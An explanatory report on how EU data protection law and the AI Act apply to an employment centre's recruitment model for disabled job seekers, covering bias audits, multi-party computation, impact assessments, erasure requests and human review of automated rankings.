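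Recruitment systems must meet the high-risk rules, including Article 10, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the centre's system is running before December 2027, it has until 2030. Article 4a already applies, so an organisation can lawfully collect data now for checks that the AI Act does not yet require. EU non-discrimination law applies to its decisions in the meantime.

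### A separate audit branch

The recruiter can meet most of these conditions by splitting the pipeline in two. One branch trains and runs the model without the disability column. The other holds that column, which the recruiter uses only to measure results.

After the recruiter sends out its decisions, a small audit team asks applicants whether they have a disability. The team stores the answers under codes that differ from those in the feature table, so Anna might be 5021 in one and 8846 in the other. A custodian outside both teams holds the list linking the codes. The custodian copies the model's decisions, replaces 5021 with 8846, and passes the copy to the audit team. A program joins it to the answers and outputs only group totals, such as 22 of 100 and 333 of 900.

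The data team uses those totals to change the model, for instance by dropping the gap. It runs the new version on the same 1,000 applications, and the audit team measures again. If the model now invites 34 of the 100 disabled applicants and 321 of the 900 others, the rates are 34% and 35.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The audit team then deletes the answers, the joined table and its copy of the decisions, and the custodian deletes the list of codes. The totals and the reasons for collecting the data stay on record.

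Some correction methods use the sensitive column in training, for example to give underrepresented groups more weight. Article 4a covers correction as well as detection, so it could allow this, but the trained model might retain health information that the recruiter has promised to delete. Changing the ordinary features and measuring again avoids this problem but may remove less bias.

Deletion fits badly with models that developers keep retraining, as Ruohonen points out. Each new version can bring the bias back, and the old totals can't be used to test it, so the recruiter would have to ask a new group of applicants each time. Bias can also build up between versions. If Anna's 14-month gap costs her an interview, her gap will be longer when she next applies. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch to guard against such feedback loops, in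 which biased outputs become future inputs (*It's complicated*, 2025).

### Measuring bias without holding the answers

The audit team still holds a list of disabled applicants, and applicants have to trust their potential employer's recruiter with it. To avoid this, *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes using multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. The research team included computer scientists, lawyers and staff of the Spanish job platform InfoJobs.

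An independent third party, such as a research centre or non-profit organisation, collects the sensitive answers. The recruitment platform sends each candidate to the third party's page with a code that contains no name. If the candidate answers, the third party turns the answer into a number G. It draws a random number R and splits G into two shares:

G⁽¹⁾ = G + R and G⁽²⁾ = −R

The hiring company gets the first share and the third party keeps the second. The third party then deletes G and R. For example, three candidates might answer 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means "has a disability" and 0 means "has none". If the random numbers are 40, 75 and 12, the company holds 41, 75 and 13, and the third party holds −40, −75 and −12. The company's shares add up to 129 and the third party's to −127. Adding the two totals gives 2, the number of disabled candidates, but neither side can tell from its own shares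 who they are. Real systems use much larger random numbers.

Candidates who don't answer get the number −1, split in the same way, so the company can't tell who answered. The two parties therefore need an extra cryptographic step to test whether a hidden number equals 1 without revealing the number. They multiply the hidden result of that test by values the company already has, such as whether it invited the candidate, and reveal only sums and rates.

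| Party | What it holds | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring company | Applications, scores, decisions, one share per candidate | Results for each group |
| Third party | One share per candidate, under a code | Each answer, at the moment of collection |
| Software provider | Reports from the hiring company | Results for each group |

He and colleagues state that neither party can access the raw answers, but in their design the third party receives each answer before splitting it, so candidates have to trust it to delete the original. Splitting the answer in the candidate's browser would remove that weakness. The design also assumes that both parties follow the protocol and never combine their shares.

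Staff could also work out a new applicant's answer from the published results, because the platform's dashboard lets them follow a single job offer day by day and compare two updates. The average outcomes in the feature table carry the same risk. He and colleagues recommend minimum numbers of candidates to keep the statistics reliable, but a minimum would not prevent this. Updating the figures only after, say, 20 new applications would make it much harder to work out one person's answer.

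InfoJobs staff tested the system on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates for 8,429 job offers, all from the first half of 2024. A run took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines. A data scientist built the system in about five months with help from colleagues, and most of the effort went into joining data sources and designing the dashboard. In separate tests on synthetic data, the protocol's results matched an ordinary calculation to about nine decimal places.

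In the industrial test, though, the company simulated the third party on its own systems and used only age and gender, which are not special category data and which candidates had already provided. Two separate organisations would probably need longer than 46 minutes because they would have to exchange messages during the calculation. Nobody has yet tested whether job seekers would tell such a third party about a disability.

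According to the study's legal analysis, a hiring company has the same trouble relying on consent as the employment centre. Consent is more likely to be valid if candidates give it to an independent body after the hiring decision. In the protocol as described, however, candidates go to the third party right after they apply, which is too early to fit this argument. There is also no guidance on who may act as the third party or how often it should check.

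He et al. expected the AI Omnibus to remain limited to development data, but they wrote before the final text. A hiring company could now probably rely on Article 4a(2) instead of consent. Condition (d) would then require it to keep the data from other parties, so an internal audit branch is the safer design. If a third party is involved, consent is the better basis, because it is unclear whether giving that party a random-looking share counts as transmitting health data.

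### Collecting the data or avoiding it

The main argument for collecting sensitive data is that organisations otherwise struggle to find and correct discrimination. Lawmakers had begun to accept this argument before the AI Act. According to *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), the UK has an exception for combating discrimination, and the Dutch government announced in 2020 that it planned one.

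Opponents reply that storing a list of disabled applicants is dangerous in itself. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* summarises their objections that the data may leak or lead to further stigma, that organisations may abuse the exception, and that having the data does not guarantee a fair system because debiasing techniques are immature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that if providers interpret the exception themselves, they may apply it inconsistently and weaken data protection. That objection is stronger under Article 4a, because many more organisations can now decide for themselves that their processing is strictly necessary.

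The alternative is anonymised recruitment, in which nobody who selects candidates sees their name, age, photograph or health information. This protects against a prejudiced reader, but hiding the disability may make things worse unless the recruiter also hides the gap, for example by giving total years of experience instead of dates. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a French trial in which volunteer firms received either anonymous or ordinary CVs at random. Firms with anonymous CVs interviewed and hired fewer minority candidates. One explanation is that they could no longer make allowances for weak points in those candidates' CVs. The trial concerned ethnic background and neighbourhood, and the volunteers were probably unusually well disposed, so the result may not carry over to disability. But an employer who saw only Anna's 14-month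 gap would have no reason to disregard it, though they might well do so if they knew why she had been out of work.

Without sensitive data, a recruiter also can't check whether anonymising worked. It can test the model on pairs of invented CVs that differ only in an employment gap. This measures how much the gap lowers an applicant's score, but not how many disabled applicants are affected.

### Small applicant pools

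The 22% rate in the table above is based on 100 disabled applicants and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 30%, which is clearly below 37%. If a small employer has 40 applicants, four of them disabled, and invites one of the four, the simple formula that He and colleagues give produces an interval from −17% to 67%. The Wilson method, which they suggest for small samples, gives about 5% to 70%, which contains only possible values but is too wide to be useful. Even with a fair invitation rate of 37%, the employer would invite none of the four about 16% of the time.

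An audit needs about 80 disabled applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 22% versus 37%. If one applicant in ten is disabled and everyone answers, that requires about 800 applicants. The InfoJobs test averaged 211 applications per job offer, so an audit of a single offer would include about 21 disabled applicants. It averaged nearly 3,200 per job title, which would leave about 106 even if only a third of disabled applicants answered, though some would be repeat applicants. Pooling offers can also hide a disadvantage at a few small companies if a large one treats applicants fairly, so He and colleagues recommend reporting both an average weighted by company size and one that counts every company equally.

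Voluntary answers cause another problem, which a larger sample doesn't solve. Suppose half of the 22 invited disabled applicants answer, but only 13 of the 78 rejected ones do. The audit would show that the recruiter invited 11 of 24, or 46%, making it look as if disabled applicants do better than everyone else. He and colleagues suggest either weighting the answers or reporting the full range of results possible given the missing answers. The range reflects the uncertainty better, but may be too wide to act on.

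A small employer therefore has a weak case for collecting disability data under Article 4a, because data that can't show whether there is a bias are hardly strictly necessary for detecting it. It would do better to stop using the gap unless it can show why the gap matters for the job, and leave the measurement of bias to a platform or recruiter with enough applicants. Anonymised recruitment doesn't depend on sample size, but it also works less well in a small pool. An employer in a small town, for example, may recognise a bookkeeper from her experience alone. For jobs reserved under Italy's Law 68, anonymising can't hide that an applicant has a disability, since that is the condition for applying, but it can hide which disability.

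If 400 of the employment centre's 2,000 candidates cannot stand for an hour, the centre can check whether the model ranks suitable employers lower for them than for the rest. The four candidates who need a sign-language interpreter are too few for a statistical comparison, so a case manager should read their rankings one by one.

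## Design duties, impact assessment and individual rights

Many of the safeguards described so far, from coded records to minimum group sizes, also help to meet legal duties. Article 25 GDPR requires a controller to build data protection into its processing, both when it plans a system and while it runs it. The measures must serve all the principles in Article 5, so they include routines for correcting a wrong work limit as well as the coding of records. By default, the controller may process only the data needed for each purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. If every case manager can open all 2,000 files unless somebody changes a setting, the centre breaches this rule even if nobody looks at a file they shouldn't.

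Article 32 covers only security, but it applies to processors as well as controllers. Its examples of security measures include pseudonymisation, encryption, the ability to restore data after a failure, and regular tests of whether the measures work.

Under both articles, the controller considers the state of the art and the cost of implementation along with the risk to people. Because the state of the art changes, a table that looked safe two years ago may need coarser columns now that an AI agent can search for a candidate for a few euros. According to the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on Article 25, a controller may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but a small budget doesn't excuse having no effective measure. The centre could therefore keep its lookup table on a separate encrypted server instead of buying a hardware security module. A hospital group with millions of patients would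 struggle to justify the same choice. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held (C-340/21) that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate.

Both articles name pseudonymisation as an example. It keeps the data team from knowing whose record it is using, and it limits the harm if the feature table leaks. It can't make an unlawful purpose lawful or correct an inaccurate record, and case managers still need the original files with names. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft of 21 May, would add a recital describing pseudonymisation as one possible security measure that controllers need not apply in every case.

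### The fine against France Travail

In early 2024, hackers broke into the systems of France Travail, the French public employment service, through organisations much like Anna Conti's centre. According to the EDPB's *Data breach*, they used social engineering, which exploits people's trust, to take over the accounts of advisers at Cap Emploi, which supports the employment of people with disabilities. They accessed the national insurance numbers, addresses and phone numbers of everyone who had registered in the past 20 years, but not the complete files, which may include health data. According to teiss, France Travail first estimated that the breach could affect up to 43 million people and later lowered the figure to 36.8 million.

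On 22 January 2026 the CNIL fined France Travail €5 million under Article 32, about 14 cents per person affected. The CNIL found the advisers' login procedure too weak and the logs inadequate for detecting abnormal behaviour. Advisers could also open the data of people they weren't supporting, which increased the amount of data the hackers could reach. France Travail had identified most of the missing measures in its own impact assessments before the processing began but had not implemented them. The CNIL took this into account when setting the fine. It also ordered France Travail to show on a fixed schedule that it had corrected the problems, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay.

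Coding the records used for analysis would not have stopped this attack, because the hackers used the accounts of advisers, who need to see names. Narrower access would have limited the damage. If Anna's centre has 20 case managers with 100 candidates each, a hijacked account should give access to 100 files instead of 2,000. With a limit of 30 files a day, the thief would need four days to read them all, which would give the centre some time to notice.

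The EDPB also lists two CNIL fines, €500,000 against Hôpital Privé de la Loire over a breach of health data and €300,000 against the company EXTIA for failing to respect individuals' rights.

### An impact assessment for the centre

Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Large-scale processing of health data is one of the cases it lists, but the GDPR doesn't say how many people make it "large-scale", and 2,000 may or may not be enough. Other guidance makes clear that the centre needs an assessment. Guidelines endorsed by the EDPB list nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. The centre has at least four, since it scores people, uses health data, deals with vulnerable people and applies new technology. Italy's data protection authority also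 published a list in 2018 of operations that need an assessment, including regular processing of data about vulnerable people such as those with disabilities. The Council's May draft would replace such national lists with one EU list, and the EDPB would provide a common template and method.

The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to candidates, and set out measures to address those risks. The centre must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, ask candidates for their views. Candidates may know of risks that staff overlook, for example that a receptionist is the sister of a local employer.

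| Risk to candidates | Measures | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker takes over a case manager's account | Two-step login, access to own candidates only, daily limit | Up to 100 files |
| Somebody on the data team recognises a candidate | Coarse columns, closed system without internet access | Candidates with rare combinations of features |
| A custodian looks up a neighbour | Logged requests, which another person reviews | One search before anybody notices |
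| A diagnosis slips from a case note into the table | Fixed form instead of text, planted names as a test | A wrong tick on the form |
| The model ranks suitable employers low for some candidates | Comparison of rankings by work limit | Groups too small to compare |
| Case managers accept rankings without thinking | Training, records of changes, random employers added to the list | Hard to measure, possibly high |
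| Copies outlive their purpose | Deletion date for every copy | Backups, for up to 90 days |

Most of these measures reduce the likelihood of harm but not its severity. If Anna's former employer learns that she has multiple sclerosis, the harm to her is much the same whether a hacker or a custodian leaked it.

If a high risk remains after the planned measures, Article 36 requires the centre to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more if the processing is complex. Recital 84 supports requiring consultation only for risks the controller cannot mitigate. This is more sensible than a literal reading of Article 36, which refers to the risk "in the absence of measures" and would send nearly every assessment to the authority. With the measures in the table, the centre could probably proceed without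 consulting the authority. It would have to consult if, for example, a vendor's system needed the full text of every case note and the centre could not reliably remove diagnoses.

Each measure also needs a named person and a date, or it may never be carried out, as happened with France Travail's measures. The centre has to review the assessment when the risk changes, for instance if it replaces the fixed forms with embeddings of the notes.

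### Notices and contracts

When the centre collects Anna's details, Article 13 requires it to tell her who is responsible, why it needs the data and on what legal basis, how long it will keep them, and what rights she has. It must also name the recipients or the kinds of recipient. Since the SRB ruling, these include an institute that will see only codes. A specific explanation, such as "A program compares your skills, your limits on work and your municipality with 250 employers, and your case manager decides which ones to contact", would help her more than "we process your data using innovative technologies".

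If the centre decides to train a model after collecting her file, it has to tell her before the training starts. Article 14 applies to information that comes from others, such as her certificate from the medical commission. The centre generally has to tell her within a month what it received and from whom.

The Council's May draft would relax Article 13 for simple, low-risk relationships, such as a craftsman's with clients. The centre would not benefit, because the draft excludes special category data from this relief and its recital excludes employment and public authorities. A controller that reuses its own data for research could publish a general notice if informing each person would take disproportionate effort. The Council's October position keeps some relief for low-risk situations, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*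 (2026).

The centre needs a contract under Article 28 with any vendor that acts as its processor. The vendor must follow documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, get permission before hiring subcontractors, help the centre answer candidates' requests, submit to audits, and delete or return the data at the end. Contracts often repeat this list almost word for word and omit details that matter in machine learning. The centre should specify that "data" includes feature tables, embeddings, saved vocabularies and models trained on its records. It should also set a deadline for the vendor to complete deletions, perhaps ten days, because the centre itself has only a month to respond to a request. The May draft would extend Article 25 to processors, which would help small centres that have to accept a vendor's system unchanged.

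### Following an erasure request

If Anna finds a job, leaves the register on 1 March and asks the centre to delete everything it holds about her, the centre must reply within a month. It can extend this deadline by two months if the request is complex.

Under Article 17 she can demand erasure if the centre no longer needs the data, if she withdraws the consent it relied on, if she successfully objects, or if the processing was unlawful. The right doesn't cover data the centre needs for a legal obligation, its public task or legal claims. The centre can therefore keep proof of her registration for as long as the law requires, but it hardly needs her phone number or the case note for that purpose. Italian heritage law also requires a public body to get authorisation before it destroys documents from its archive. The centre should get approval for whole classes of files in advance, or it will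 have to ask the archive authority about a single case note within the month it has to answer her request.

The custodians first look up her code, 48213, in the lookup table. They shouldn't delete that row yet, because her details would remain in the later copies and the code is the only reliable way to find them.

The data team can then remove her screened record and her 250 rows in the feature table. It also has to recompute averages that include her placements. As with a newcomer, anyone who sees the averages before and after the change may be able to work out her outcome. Deleting records in monthly batches makes this harder, as long as a batch includes several people from the same group.

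Training and test sets are usually frozen copies, which developers like to keep so that they can reproduce results, but that is a poor reason to keep a person's records. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but the documentation can describe the training data without containing it.

Article 17 applies to the model only if the model still holds personal data, and it has no general exception for requests that take a lot of effort. The team can remove Anna from a nearest-neighbour model by deleting her rows. A LightGBM model needs retraining, but this takes minutes for a table of this size, so the centre has little excuse for not doing it. The centre could retrain every three months and remove everybody who has left since the last time, but no court has decided whether that counts as acting "without undue delay". Nor has the Court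 of Justice decided what the developer of a large language model must do when retraining would cost millions, or whether it would be enough to filter the person's name from the output. Such a filter is difficult to call erasure because it leaves the data in place.

Logs that record full inputs, as the Veneto system's do, keep Anna's profile unless they are edited, and editing them undermines their value as evidence. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. The centre can avoid most of this conflict by logging only the code, the time, the model version and the employers shown, and by deleting the log on a fixed date.

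Few organisations can remove one person from a backup. If the centre makes a backup every night, keeps each for 90 days and deletes Anna's data on 20 March, it will delete the last backup containing her data on 17 June. The ICO accepts that a British controller may put such data "beyond use" in the meantime, provided it tells the person. The centre also needs a list of deleted codes, because restoring a backup would bring back her row in the lookup table, which it would have to delete again. Alternatively, it can encrypt each candidate's data with a separate key and destroy Anna's key, which makes her data unreadable in every copy, including the backups. The keys for 2,000 candidates take up 64 kilobytes, but the centre must not keep them in the same backups.

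Article 19 requires the centre to tell everyone who received her data about the deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The custodians can then delete her row from the lookup table. The centre will still hold her request and its reply, with her name on them, because it has to be able to prove that it complied.

Retention periods should make most such requests unnecessary. If 250 people leave the register each year and the centre keeps their files for 20 years, a thief would find the files of 5,000 former candidates as well as those of the 2,000 current ones. Keeping the files for only two years would reduce the number of former candidates exposed to 500.

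### Access, and data the controller can't match to a name

An access request under Article 15 is handled in much the same way. The custodians look up 48213 and collect every copy. Anna can ask for the features and rankings as well as the details she supplied, and the centre must explain the columns, because she could not understand a list of zeros and ones. In 2023 the Court held (C-154/21) that a controller answering an access request must generally name the actual recipients, whereas a notice may give only the categories of recipient.

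The Commission had proposed letting controllers refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. This could have harmed a rejected applicant seeking evidence of discrimination. The Council's May draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate abusive intent, such as an offer to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. Its recital also mentions requests meant to burden public authorities, and a centre might be tempted to invoke that wording against a persistent candidate.

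Under Article 11, a controller that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to collect or keep extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can demonstrate that it can't identify the person, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access and erasure, don't apply. The centre can't rely on Article 11 while it holds the lookup table, but a research institute with only coded records can. If Anna writes to the institute, it may answer that it can't tell which record is hers.

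Anna regains these rights if she supplies information that identifies her record, such as the code 48213, but she has never seen her code. If she sends her birth year, municipality and percentage instead, the institute can't rule out that the request came from a neighbour hoping to learn her limits on work. The simplest solution is for the centre to verify her identity and forward the request under her code. Article 11 also gives controllers an incentive to destroy the lookup table early and keep detailed records without having to act on people's requests. Destroying the table is often good practice, but the centre should coarsen the records at the same time.

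### When data leak with or without the key

A controller must report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk (Article 33). If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned (Article 34). A processor has to inform the controller without undue delay. Pseudonymisation affects both decisions, but less than many controllers hope:

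| What leaks | What a thief can learn | Report to the authority | Tell candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse table without the lookup table | Little about any one person | Perhaps not | No |
| Detailed table without the lookup table | Health details of people with recognisable combinations | Yes | Probably |
| Lookup table alone | Who is on a register for disabled people | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed table and lookup table | Every candidate's work limits, by tax code | Yes | Yes |
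| Encrypted backup, with its key safe | Nothing | Usually not | No |

Article 34 exempts a controller from telling people about a breach of their data if measures such as encryption make the data unintelligible to anyone not authorised to access it. Replacing names with codes doesn't do this, because a note such as "cannot stand for more than an hour" remains readable.

A stolen HMAC key does not identify anyone by itself. But if a coded table leaked earlier and the centre judged the risk low, the theft of the key changes that assessment, and the centre may then have to report the leak to the supervisory authority and notify the people affected. It therefore needs its record of past breaches, which Article 33 requires it to keep even for breaches it did not report.

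The Council's May draft would require controllers to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. It keeps the reporting deadline at 72 hours, although the Commission wanted to extend it to 96. Controllers would report through national entry points instead of the single EU portal the Commission proposed, and White reports that the October position kept the national entry points. According to CNIL's *Data breach*, the EDPB adopted a common notification template in June 2026.

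### Scores that others rely on

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank refused a loan to a person, OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held (C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when it concludes, carries out or ends a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection,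 since the bank can't explain a score it didn't calculate. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so people don't have to object first.

A vendor that sells scores of job applicants could be in SCHUFA's position. If recruiters invite nobody who scores below 60, the vendor probably makes an automated decision each time it produces a score. Labelling the report "for information only" doesn't change this. If the vendor instead runs the system on the recruiting organisation's instructions, that organisation is the controller and is responsible for the decision.

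Automated decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If they are based on health data, Article 22(4) also requires either explicit consent or the substantial public interest exception. The centre's best ground for using Anna's health data is the employment exception, which doesn't meet that requirement, so the centre needs a human to make the decision much more than an ordinary recruiter does.

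The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have turned the right in Article 22 into a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of these changes from the Council's first compromise. The May draft amends the article but still words it as a right. Its recital would let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which mostly matters to private recruiters. In the Parliament, a joint draft report of June 2026 largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

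Under guidelines endorsed by the EDPB, a human decision counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. Punzi and colleagues analyse a system in which recruitment staff make the final choice, but warn that these staff may struggle to oversee it if the supplier of the underlying language model discloses too little. Zhao and Wei found that none of the 40 works they coded establishes that a system can safely make the final employment decision alone.

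If a system ranks 250 employers for Anna and her case manager reads only the first 20, nobody reviews the other 230, however carefully the case manager checks the top 20. The system could add five employers drawn at random from the rest. If ten of the 230 would suit her, the five would include at least one of them only about 20% of the time. Over 50 similar candidates, case managers would see a suitable employer that the model had ranked too low about ten times, enough to show that something is wrong with the model.

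The case manager also needs to see why an employer ranks where it does, and must be free to change the order without justifying it to a supervisor each time. Matching a candidate by hand took staff in Villafranca at least half an hour, so a review that takes 20 seconds is probably a formality. The centre should record how often case managers change a ranking, though a low rate may only mean that the model is good. To check whether case managers catch errors, it can mix in invented candidates with obviously bad rankings, such as a warehouse job in first place for somebody who can't lift more than 10 kg. If case managers approve most of these, a court could reasonably find that the model is making the decisions.
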